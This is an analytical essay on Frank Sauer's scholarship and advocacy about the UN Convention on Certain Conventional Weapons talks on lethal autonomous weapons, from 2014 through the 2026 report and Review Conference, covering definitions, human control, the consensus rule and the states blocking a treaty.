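# Frank Sauer on the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva

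## Who Frank Sauer is and how the Geneva talks work

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is the United Nations' term for weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Diplomats have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether international law should ban or restrict them. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The talks have so far produced eleven non-binding principles but no treaty. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the states agreed in November 2026 to two more years of discussion without committing to binding rules.

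Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, has written about these talks since the first meeting and has taken part in them as an expert.

### Sauer's work and affiliations

Sauer heads research at the university's Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight. Most of his work concerns nuclear weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence and robotics, according to the institute's profile, *PD Dr. Frank Sauer*. He has testified as an expert before the German parliament, and in 2022 he and his co-author Elvira Rosert won the Bernard Brodie Prize for research on how to regulate autonomy in weapons.

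According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, Sauer has belonged since 2010 to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars founded in 2009. ICRAC co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a treaty since 2013. Sauer also serves on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of researchers with funding from the German Foreign Office. iPRAW (2017) described its mission as supplying independent information and advice to the government experts in Geneva.

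Sauer analyses the talks and also openly advocates binding rules. According to the preface to Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2018 he was scientific coordinator of a task force that the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, had set up partly to press for a global ban. Readers can check his reports of who said what in Geneva against other people's, but his judgements of what states ought to do are those of an advocate as well as a scholar.

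### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Sauer's definition of an autonomous weapon has changed. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) separated automatic weapons from autonomous ones. He classed the Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a button, as automatic because it repeats programmed actions within tight limits and against lifeless targets. An autonomous weapon would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack a variety of targets. He admitted even then that the line was artificial.

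By 2021 Sauer had given up the distinction between the two words. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) wrote that engineers have no agreed border between them, and he turned instead to the steps of an attack: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, selecting it, engaging it and assessing the effect. Machines already do some of this in many weapons. For example, a drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation performs part of the finding. An autonomous weapon completes the whole cycle without human intervention. The debate centres on selecting and engaging, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the critical functions. ICRC (2021) pointed out that if a machine performs both, the person who launches the weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

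Autonomous weapons already exist under this definition. Sauer's best example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radar signals without human supervision. Phalanx now counts too. In his 2021 view, regulation should focus on what a weapon attacks, because destroying an incoming missile raises no humanitarian concern, whereas the debate began with the worry about machines targeting people.

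He uses the official term LAWS but thinks it is misleading, because weapons can be objectionable without being lethal (blinding lasers, for example) and because "autonomy" suggests a capacity to reason and bear responsibility that machines lack.

The other disputed term is meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep real, informed control over the use of force. Article 36, an organisation in the campaign, introduced it at the end of 2013 as an alternative to the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment". Campaigners objected that an official might decide that no human judgement was appropriate in some situations. In 2016 Sauer described existing practice as requiring a weapon's operator to have enough information about the target, sufficient control over the weapon and the ability to assess its effects. The operator also needs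 time to think, because a machine that works too fast for that dominates the decision even if a person still presses the button.

In 2014 it was still an open question how much of this could be left to software before human control stopped being meaningful. Sauer called "meaningful human control" an "empty signifier" that year and expected the parties to fight over its meaning. In 2021 he said no single standard could fit every case. A frigate's defence system that fires only at incoming missiles, for short periods on the open sea, can remain under human control even though it selects and engages targets by itself. A gun on a tank in a city needs a person who understands the situation well to trigger every shot.

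### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW contains general provisions, and its five protocols set out the bans and restrictions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), any state that has joined the CCW (a "High Contracting Party") may propose a further protocol on weapons the existing ones don't cover. The parties must then adopt it, either at an ordinary meeting or at a Review Conference, the main meeting they hold about every five years.

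After that, each state decides for itself whether to be bound. The *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) requires a joining state to accept at least two protocols and makes the rest optional. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only those that consent.

Twenty is a low threshold for a treaty with 128 parties. Adoption is harder because the parties decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no state objects. A single government can therefore prevent all the others from adopting a protocol on autonomous weapons in the CCW, even though it would be free to stay out of the protocol itself. It can also block a mandate, the decision that sets what the experts may work on, for how long and towards what result.

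Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, thought the consensus rule was part of the CCW's appeal. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), she wrote that the rule was clearly important to member states, and recalled that the UN General Assembly, where the subject had also come up, decides by majority. If she is right, the veto it gives each state helped to get the talks started.

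By Sauer's account, the CCW has a mixed record. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them. But its protocol on mines did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada and other governments worked with non-governmental organisations outside the CCW and concluded the Ottawa Treaty in 1997. A ban on cluster munitions followed in 2008, again outside the CCW, and the CCW's own negotiations on those weapons failed in 2011.

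The campaign took the laser ban as its model, and ICRC (2026) still cites it to show that preventive regulation works. Sauer was more cautious about the comparison in 2014 and 2016, arguing that autonomous weapons matter far more to armed forces than blinding lasers ever did, and that countless university laboratories and companies develop the underlying technology for civilian purposes. His caution seems right. The laser protocol proves that CCW parties can ban a weapon in advance, but it is weak evidence that they would ban one their militaries badly want.

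The talks on LAWS began with a consensus decision in November 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017, after an earlier session was cancelled because states had not paid their dues. All parties may take part in the group, but only about eighty states attend, according to SWP (2022), a research institute in Berlin. The group also decides by consensus.

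### Sauer's view of the first meetings

*Autonome Waffensysteme* (2014) reports on the first informal meeting, held from 13 to 16 May 2014. Sauer wrote it with Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund, who had long studied the military uses of new technology. Representatives of 87 states attended the meeting. Five parties (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See) called for a ban. No state defended or advocated developing LAWS, although the Czech Republic, Israel and the United States mentioned possible advantages. Many other states, including Germany, stressed that they wanted to preserve meaningful human control.

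The invited military experts spoke of a potential "game changer" but showed no enthusiasm, partly because such weapons fit poorly into military command structures. Participants argued most about the law. Most of the invited legal experts thought the laws of war did not necessarily rule the weapons out, since a machine might one day tell civilians from combatants and keep force proportionate. Other lawyers and roboticists doubted that anyone could program such ambiguous decisions in the foreseeable future, and asked who would answer for an unlawful killing. Sauer and Altmann saw ethics as the greatest problem, because the campaign's objection to machines deciding on force against people would still apply even if the machines became accurate.

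Sauer published a longer version alone in the Global Governance Spotlight series, where he asked why the subject had risen so quickly. Experienced CCW delegates considered the speed unprecedented. Human Rights Watch (2014) also wrote that the issue had "vaulted to the top" of the disarmament agenda in under two years, though it coordinated the campaign and had its own reasons to stress momentum.

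Sauer offered two explanations without choosing between them. Governments might genuinely want rules, and also want to show that the CCW could still act after its failure on cluster munitions. Or the states best able to build LAWS might instead be using the process to let their opponents' efforts fail over the coming years. He named the United States, Israel, China, Russia and Britain as the likely candidates. He also noted that the CCW was notorious for letting good ideas fail quietly.

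By October 2016 Sauer sounded more hopeful. He called the talks "exceptionally dynamic" and counted fourteen countries in favour of a preventive ban. No country had vigorously defended LAWS, and only Israel and the United States had argued that they might bring benefits. He repeated his line about good ideas dying a slow death, but no longer listed states that might be stalling.

Kane, writing about the same period, also lists fourteen states calling for a ban but gives less reason for optimism. According to the Carnegie Council article, Israel and the United States said explicitly at the 2015 meeting that they were keeping the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. In 2016, China and Russia mostly reacted to other delegations without stating their own positions. Sauer found the lack of open support for the weapons encouraging, but it was a weak sign because under a consensus rule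 a state that has said nothing can still object when the decision comes.

### The four outcomes he saw in 2016

In the same article, Sauer set out four ways the talks might end. One was a legally binding, preventive ban, agreed by consensus in the CCW and therefore accepted by the major military powers. He thought this was possible because so many governments had voiced unease, but it would take considerable political will and new methods of verification. If a weapon can be made fully autonomous just by changing a software setting, an inspector will struggle to tell whether it was acting on its own at a particular moment.

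States might instead agree on restrictions short of a ban, such as allowing autonomous attacks only on military equipment. A non-binding agreement on best practices would be weaker still. Sauer expected such a code of conduct to emphasise rigorous legal reviews of new weapons and compliance with existing humanitarian law.

Sauer said the talks might also produce nothing. A technologically leading country might then field autonomous weapons, others would follow, and an arms race would begin. He added that one could argue the world was already heading towards one, since the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the British Brimstone could pick out targets by themselves in the last phase of flight.

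Sauer wanted the ban. He reasoned that as long as no one possesses the weapons, a verifiable ban is the best solution for everybody, because it stops the arms race at the start and frees money for civilian research. The dangers he hoped to avert were mostly strategic. Swarms of small, hard-to-detect machines could make a disarming surprise attack easier and so put nuclear forces at risk. Two adversaries' systems could interact at high speed in ways nobody had tested, as trading algorithms have done on stock markets, and turn a crisis into a war. The technology would also spread easily, including to extremist groups. He also made the ethical argument that letting an algorithm decide to kill infringes human dignity.

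This case for a ban was weakest on two points. The ban had to be verifiable, and by Sauer's own account only a few arms control experts had begun to work out how to verify it. It also assumed that nobody yet had the weapons, which was true only under his 2016 definition, before he counted Harpy and Phalanx as autonomous. In 2021 he therefore wrote of "regulation" rather than a "ban", meaning a positive obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. In 2016 he had called control and prohibition two sides of the same coin, and he now added that they were different ways of approaching the problem.

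In October 2016, Sauer recommended that the Review Conference that December set up a group of governmental experts with a strong mandate to prepare new international law, preferably a ban. He also recommended that states, above all the members of the European Union, prohibit the weapons at home in the meantime. If the CCW process failed, he said, like-minded states could pursue a ban by other means. The conference did create the group.

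## Why Sauer thinks the talks have not produced a treaty

In *Stepping back from the brink*, published online in February 2021, Sauer gives two reasons for the deadlock: autonomy is difficult to put into the language of arms control, and armed forces expect so much from it that they are unwilling to give it up. Because the CCW works by consensus, any state that wants to keep its options open can block an agreement.

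### The search for a definition

Some delegations still held in 2019 that the talks could not advance until states agreed on what lethal autonomous weapons systems are. Sauer thinks trying to define them was a mistake from the start. Arms control negotiators usually define a weapon before restricting it. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for counting nuclear weapons, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied on defining and counting military hardware.

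That method fails with autonomy because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, including old ones. Sauer had already warned in 2016 that an inspector would struggle to tell an autonomous weapon from any other. The sensors and software may also be spread across several places, making it unclear where one weapon ends and the next begins.

Sauer's contrast between a frigate's missile defence and a tank gun in a city shows the problem with a list of technical criteria. Both weapons could select and engage targets by themselves, yet he accepts this only on the frigate. Banning both would take away a defence that saves sailors' lives, but a definition that left both out would permit what campaigners fear most. Even the frigate's autonomous fire might kill pilots if missiles and crewed aircraft attacked it in large numbers, though Sauer would be prepared to excuse this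 afterwards as desperate self-defence.

Sauer therefore wants states to agree on which steps of an attack a human must perform, and in what circumstances. Designers can build some of these requirements into the weapon, for example into its operator's screens and controls, but commanders have to decide the rest case by case. Such a rule is much harder to draft than a ban on an object, and in 2021 Sauer thought that neither diplomats nor campaigners were yet well versed in the language it needs.

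He also accused some participants of complaining about the missing definition in order to justify "political heel-dragging". In *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften*, Sauer (2018) had already called the insistence on a categorical definition a *Hemmschuh*, a drag on the talks. He named no culprits in either text, and the charge is hard to prove because a government acting in good faith might also want to know exactly what it was signing.

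China's definition gives the charge some support. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) report that China would count only systems able to modify or expand their own strategic mission. The Israeli Harpy would presumably fall outside that definition, so China could accept a ban on those terms and keep such weapons. But a narrow category need not be a delaying tactic. France and Germany also proposed prohibiting systems that can change their own mission, while regulating less autonomous ones.

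### Why autonomy is hard to give up

Sauer calls blinding lasers an "exotic niche capability" that armed forces could give up without losing much. Landmines and cluster munitions had particular uses, but other weapons could partly replace them. He sees no such replacement for autonomy, because its advantages come from operating without constant human control. One person could direct hundreds of machines, and a weapon that needs no radio link is harder to detect and jam. The most important advantage is speed. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its operator's command, so it will react more slowly than an opponent's autonomous weapon.

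The CCW parties banned neither mines nor cluster munitions, so the comparison with those weapons is less encouraging than it seems. If armed forces valued them too highly for the parties to reach a consensus, even though other weapons could partly replace them, a treaty on autonomy had poor prospects from the start.

Sauer saw little appetite for restraint in the United States, China and Russia, which were all drawing on civilian technology to make their weapons more autonomous. He called the United States unwavering in its position that it would keep exploring ways to use autonomy in weapons' critical functions while complying with humanitarian law. India hoped to skip a stage of development and close the gap with more advanced armed forces. He said less about Israel, mentioning it alongside Australia as a country with an advanced military that attached great importance to autonomy.

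China is the hardest of these states to classify, because it has said that it supports a ban. In 2018 Sauer called its signals unclear. He was blunter in *There’s a danger that things operating at machine speed can spin out*, an undated interview with International Reports, evidently from Donald Trump's first term, in which he doubted that China would sign a treaty and said it loved to create "this kind of diplomatic smokescreen". He thought the Chinese were aware of the danger, since they had coined the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which fighting becomes too fast for human thought.

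Later evidence on China is mixed. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues note that a Chinese position paper explicitly supported regulation in autumn 2021, but they too doubt that China would submit to it. The consensus rule makes China's sincerity hard to test, because China can support a ban without giving anything up as long as Russia and the United States can be expected to object.

Sauer uses the security dilemma to explain why governments that understand the risks still build autonomous weapons. Each side does so because it cannot be sure that the other will refrain. In the interview, he recalled a remark by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, that the United States did not want to cross the Rubicon first but had to be ready to cross it second.

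Sauer's two causes are more closely connected than his article suggests. If nobody can see from outside whether a weapon is autonomous, a government has little reason to trust a rival's promise to keep humans in control. He said in the interview that he did not know whether such a promise could ever be verified.

The general state of diplomacy made things worse. Sauer uses "arms control winter" to mean the decay of existing agreements and the reluctance to make new ones. The United States and Russia no longer had a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the nuclear deal with Iran was faltering, and he feared for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. He expected no breakthrough while Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were in power.

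That last point overstates the role of individual leaders. American delegates also opposed a new treaty in autumn 2021, under Joe Biden, and resisted central parts of a draft text in August 2024. The military interests Sauer described explain this opposition better than a change of president does.

### Obstruction in 2021, 2022 and 2024

The CCW parties need consensus even on how they meet. Sauer (2021) recalled on the ICRC's blog that other international bodies moved their formal sessions online during the pandemic, but the CCW parties could not agree on a procedure, so diplomats had to continue informally.

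The group met again in August 2021, four months before a Review Conference. The following month, Sauer wrote that discussion had become more constructive. Many participants were converging on a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest. But he added that "at least a handful of States Parties are clearly having none of it", and he took their conduct in August as a sign that they intended to keep the group from making progress.

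Sauer did not name them. In its account of the next session that autumn, Human Rights Watch (2021) lists India, Russia and the United States as the most notable opponents of a new treaty. Most of the states that gave a view wanted new law, including at least twenty that spoke individually.

In March 2022 Russia boycotted the talks in connection with its invasion of Ukraine. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, it still used the forum to justify the invasion, and many delegates left the room during its closing remarks. The three researchers judged that the talks had in effect failed, because the group could decide nothing without Russia. They also thought it very likely that states would declare the group a failure after its July session. This was too pessimistic, since the parties renewed the group's mandate in 2023. Still, the boycott shows that under the consensus rule a conflict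 that has little to do with autonomy can halt work on it, a weakness that Sauer mentions only in general terms in his 2021 article.

Under the 2023 mandate, the group had three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it during the discussions. In *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, Varella (2024) reports that in the last week of August 2024 the chair presented four versions of the text's characterisation of LAWS in five days, each weaker than the one before. China, Russia, Türkiye and the United States were among the delegations that considered a characterisation essential for moving forward. Panama complained that the last version dropped the phrases "nominal human input" and "human intervention", although most of the delegations present supported them.

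Russia also considered it premature to organise the text around prohibitions and regulations. It proposed deleting another paragraph that required the effects of LAWS to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The United States also strongly opposed that paragraph.

Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that wanted to move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, so her title reflects a campaigner's view. But she quotes the delegations at length, and the quotations support her main point. They also show that an objecting state seldom has to use its veto openly. The chair would eventually need every delegation's consent, so he had a reason to weaken his text in advance.

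### The objecting states' case

Russia, India and the United States argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient. In a 2019 paper that Sauer quotes, Russia wrote that states could meet concerns about LAWS through "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms". Those norms already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or that cause excessive civilian harm. Using a weapon that cannot meet these standards is illegal even without a new treaty, so a ban on weapons that can meet them needs some other justification.

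The objections of August 2024 followed from this position. The United States argued that existing law did not require predictability or explainability, and Russia said that these were not legal categories. The United States, Russia, India and Israel preferred wording the group had already agreed on, because reaching it had taken so much work. Pakistan replied that the group did not need a three-year mandate to readopt old conclusions.

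The second argument is that autonomy could make war less cruel. Machines don't panic or take revenge, and since they have no life to protect, they can wait before returning fire. One day they might also tell soldiers from civilians better than people do. Sauer attributes this argument to the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, among others, and cites a US paper submitted to the group in 2019. The American preference for the term "human judgment" over "human control" is consistent with this argument. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, the United States understands "control" as direct manual intervention in the weapon, but wants to control the weapon's effects instead.

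Sauer conceded in 2021 that machines might eventually improve compliance with the laws of war, though they could not yet do so. Even then, he would still object on grounds of human dignity, because an algorithm reduces the soldier it selects to a data point. To critics who complain that nobody can define dignity, he answers that the laws of war already depend on concepts that are hard to pin down. They define civilians only by what they are not, and nobody can quantify proportionality.

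Sauer's strategic argument is that machines fail in ways that are dangerous at high speed. Even careful programmers leave between 0.1 and 0.5 errors in every thousand lines of code, and the software of a modern fighter jet runs to millions of lines. In a wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the machines used force that the humans had not intended. Sauer also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov relied on a gut feeling and on his experience with an unreliable system, and Sauer thinks a fully automated system could not have made that decision. He also argues that no country can expect to keep a lead in autonomous weapons for as long as the United States kept its lead in stealth aircraft,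 because the technology spreads so easily.

These dangers give the great powers a selfish reason to accept limits, which the appeal to dignity does not. But much of the evidence for them consists of analogies and a single wargame, and a general staff may well be more persuaded by the advantage of a weapon that reacts faster than the enemy's. Neither argument fully answers Russia's claim that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch has a better reply, which is that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. Even if every country implements the law faithfully, one may field a system that another considers illegal.

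### Whether states still disagree about definitions

In September 2021 Sauer wrote that arguments over definitions no longer plagued the talks as much as they once had. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attended the September 2025 session as an observer and found the group still divided over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system.

States disagreed about whether to remove the word "lethal". Those that wanted to remove it had become more willing to compromise, probably because a broader meaning had been proposed that included injuries and damage to objects. States also disagreed about whether a weapon must identify its target, as well as select and engage it, to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, and whether it must do all of these things by itself. If the definition requires a weapon to perform all three functions by itself, a weapon whose operator identifies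 the target would fall outside the definition and might not be covered by a treaty, even if the weapon then selects and engages the target without help.

The talks have borne out part of Sauer's argument. In 2025, states broadly agreed that selecting and engaging targets belong in the definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which is the functional view he had urged. But they still have to decide which weapons a functional definition covers, and governments can argue about functions as stubbornly as about hardware. Discussing human control did not resolve the difficulty either. Sauer had thought in 2021 that states could reach consensus on shared language about it, but some objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because they found it ambiguous.

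The events of 2026 support him more strongly. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, had the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

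Eleven weeks later, the Review Conference failed to open negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News describes the same outcome. If the missing definition had been the main obstacle, the September report should have made negotiations easier to start. Defenders of the search for definitions could reply that governments still lack a shared definition because they read the report's wording differently, but that would not explain an objection to negotiating at all.

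### The consensus rule and the interests behind it

Without the consensus rule, negotiations would probably have begun by now. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said the chair's text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 the number had risen above seventy, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. In the General Assembly, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject that October, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than voting for a treaty, but this much support would have been more than enough to start negotiations under majority rule.

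The same consensus rule did not prevent the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, however, because no government wanted those weapons enough to object. A state blocks consensus only when it has a reason to, and abolishing the rule would not remove that reason. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, and if a majority outvoted them, they could decline to join the treaty.

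The consensus rule explains better than the military powers' interests why the many governments that want a treaty have not been able to negotiate one in the CCW. But those interests explain why no treaty binds the countries building the weapons. Sauer was mainly concerned with a treaty that would bind those countries, since the arms race and accidental escalation he feared would come from them, so he was right to put their interests ahead of the procedure.

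## The 2019 guiding principles and the group's mandates

Despite the consensus rule, the CCW parties have been able to agree on texts, but only on non-binding ones. In November 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles on LAWS. They have also given the group a series of mandates. Delegations fight hard over the wording of these mandates because it determines whether the experts may draft a treaty or only discuss one.

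### What the eleven principles contain

The group had agreed on ten of the principles in 2018 and added the one on human-machine interaction a year later. Five refer expressly to international law. Humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons (principle a), and human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with it (c). States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control (d), and they must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal (e). They should also consider how the technology could help them uphold the law (h).

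The other six do not mention law. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (b). Developers should guard against hacking, acquisition by terrorists and proliferation (f), and should assess risks during design and testing (g). Policymakers should not treat the machines as people (i) or hamper peaceful uses of the technology (j). The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations (k).

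The German Foreign Office called the 2019 report "an important milestone" and the principles a "politically binding regulation". The campaign tended to find the principles redundant and complained that CCW diplomacy was moving "at a snail's pace". Sauer reports both reactions in his February 2021 article without openly siding with either.

Germany's description overstated the principles. According to the preamble, international law and ethical perspectives "should guide the continued work of the Group", so the principles were mostly instructions from the parties to their own diplomats. They did not bind governments to any new rules. The campaign had a point in calling principles (a) and (e) "redundant", since they largely restate existing law. But the word does not fit principle (c), because no treaty on the conduct of war had dealt with human-machine interaction as such.

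Sauer counted five of the eleven guiding principles as legal and found none that referred to ethical implications. His count is correct if a legal principle is one that mentions international law. Another reader might count six, since accountability, the subject of principle (b), is partly legal. Sauer is also right about ethics, which the parties mention only in the preamble.

Sauer thought this showed how heavily the talks had come to focus on law. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that the weapons would violate human dignity. None of the eleven principles addresses that objection.

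Sauer was more hopeful about principle (b), which he thought already pointed towards an obligation to keep weapons under human control. This reading is generous, because a government can hold a commander responsible for everything a weapon does after launch without giving that commander any say in which targets it attacks. Principle (c) comes closer to what Sauer wants, because it makes the extent of human involvement depend on the weapon and the operational context. The word "control" appears only in principle (d).

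### The mandates from 2013 to 2023

The first mandate, in 2013, only told the chair to hold an informal meeting at which states would discuss LAWS and the new technologies behind them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties created the group to explore options and agree on possible recommendations. From 2017 on, the group could meet that mandate through discussion alone.

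Sauer noted that the mandate of November 2019 was the first to require a specific outcome. In 2020 and 2021 the group was to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for LAWS, a phrase vague enough to cover a treaty, a code of conduct or a list of existing legal requirements. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2020), Elvira Rosert and Sauer judged that the mandate was still weak. Their verdict was fair by the standard Sauer had set in 2016, when he asked for a strong mandate to prepare new international law. The group then lost much of its time to the pandemic. It postponed its first meeting of 2020, later holding it partly online, and had to shelve the second.

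By September 2021 Sauer thought that the parties needed tangible results at the Sixth Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December. The parties instead agreed on another mandate. They told the group to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, taking into account the CCW's existing protocols, among other options. The mandate appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The reference to protocols made a treaty one of the options, but a voluntary exchange of information would also have counted as a measure. The group had ten days for this in 2022, five of them during the session that Russia boycotted.

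In November 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. That decision, repeated in the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), answered part of Rosert and Sauer's criticism by giving the group a document to write. The group met formally for thirty days over three years to work on it. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, later said that his draft had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technological questions.

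The rest of the criticism still applied. The parties had left the nature of the instrument open, so no government had to concede that new law was necessary. Several delegations spent three years improving the text and then opposed a treaty.

### Sauer's three steps

In February 2021 Sauer proposed how the group could define the vague phrase "normative and operational framework". He wanted states first to agree on shared language that would describe autonomy by its functions, as he does, and affirm that humans must keep some form of control over weapons. Which adjective they used for that control mattered little to him. He thought consensus on this was achievable, partly because a German webcast on the subject in April 2020 had drawn 320 registered participants from 63 CCW parties.

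Since no single standard of control fits every weapon, the group's diplomats, soldiers and lawyers would then examine specific systems in specific situations and compare how human control worked in each. Sauer considered the group uniquely suited to this.

States would use these studies to develop a control scheme that varied with the weapon, its surroundings, its targets and the length of the mission. The scheme would set minimum standards for the weapon's design and levels of human supervision for its use, along with the tactics and procedures that supervision requires. An anti-missile system on a ship and a gun in a city would fall under the same obligation but have to meet different requirements.

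The order makes sense because delegates who disagree about the general principle may still agree that a particular operator in a particular scenario knows too little to authorise a strike. Armed forces would also find a scheme built on such cases easier to apply. One weakness of the proposal is that a state that wants no new rules has no reason to take the third step after the second.

Sauer hoped that the public would supply the motive. He cited a survey for the campaign in which opposition to LAWS rose from 56 per cent in 2016 to 61 per cent in 2018. Majorities opposed the weapons even in the United States (52 per cent), China (59) and Russia (60). If those figures were right, public opposition had no visible effect on Russian diplomacy in 2026.

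Sauer thought the group was unlikely to produce more than soft law, such as a political declaration or a catalogue of best practices, even if it completed all three steps, and he considered a complete breakdown possible. He compared the work to a marathon. He thought the CCW had already been useful as an "information hub and norm incubator", whatever the outcome of the talks.

### The two-tier approach

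Seven months later, Sauer could describe on the ICRC's blog what a regulation might look like. The ICRC had just recommended new binding law, which it rarely does, and he called the recommendation a major milestone. He expected it to carry weight, as the ICRC's positions on blinding lasers and landmines had.

The two-tier approach would prohibit two kinds of weapon. The ICRC, the campaign and a group of ten states particularly wanted to ban autonomous attacks on people. The ICRC and many states also wanted to ban weapons that nobody can adequately control, because their effects may be unforeseeable or indiscriminate. Autonomous attacks on other targets, such as military vehicles, would remain legal within limits of time and place, and designers and commanders would have to preserve human control.

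This approach resolves a difficulty in Sauer's position. A frigate could still defend itself against missiles while a drone that hunts soldiers would be illegal, and nobody would need to draw a line between "automatic" and "autonomous". He warned, however, that both the approach and the idea of making it legally binding were far from universally accepted.

### The draft text and the report of September 2026

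At the start of 2026, the prospects for an agreed text looked reasonable. After a consultation in January, Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) reported "cautious optimism" along with remaining concerns. The draft then under discussion, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already contained wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus, including a functional description of LAWS.

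The chair turned the text into a draft final report and circulated it on 7 July. It included much of what Sauer had described in 2021. ICRC (2026) welcomed its prohibitions, above all a ban on using LAWS whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft also required human judgement and control, with four specific measures that the ICRC valued as practical guidance.

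Much of this was dropped in the last week. UNODA lists a revised draft for the session dated 3 September, one day before the deadline. On the final day, Reuters reported that opposition from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group did adopt a report that day. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting.

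*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of what remained. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing. States should operate the weapons under responsible human command and limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target. They should be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much. Here too, responsibility cannot be transferred to machines.

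Sauer's first step is therefore largely complete, five years after he proposed it. The description is functional. The United States, which had resisted much of the chair's text, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. But states agreed on control as a means of complying with existing law, whereas Sauer had wanted an obligation to keep humans in control for its own sake. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide for itself on the forms and methods of control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

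His case studies have begun, but outside the formal talks. During the September session the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four workshops in which delegates worked through realistic combat scenarios. The workshops were at 8:30 in the morning, and attendance was optional. The United States and India have since called for voluntary exchanges on national practice. States that oppose new law can easily support such exchanges, because they can compare practices for years without accepting a limit on any of them.

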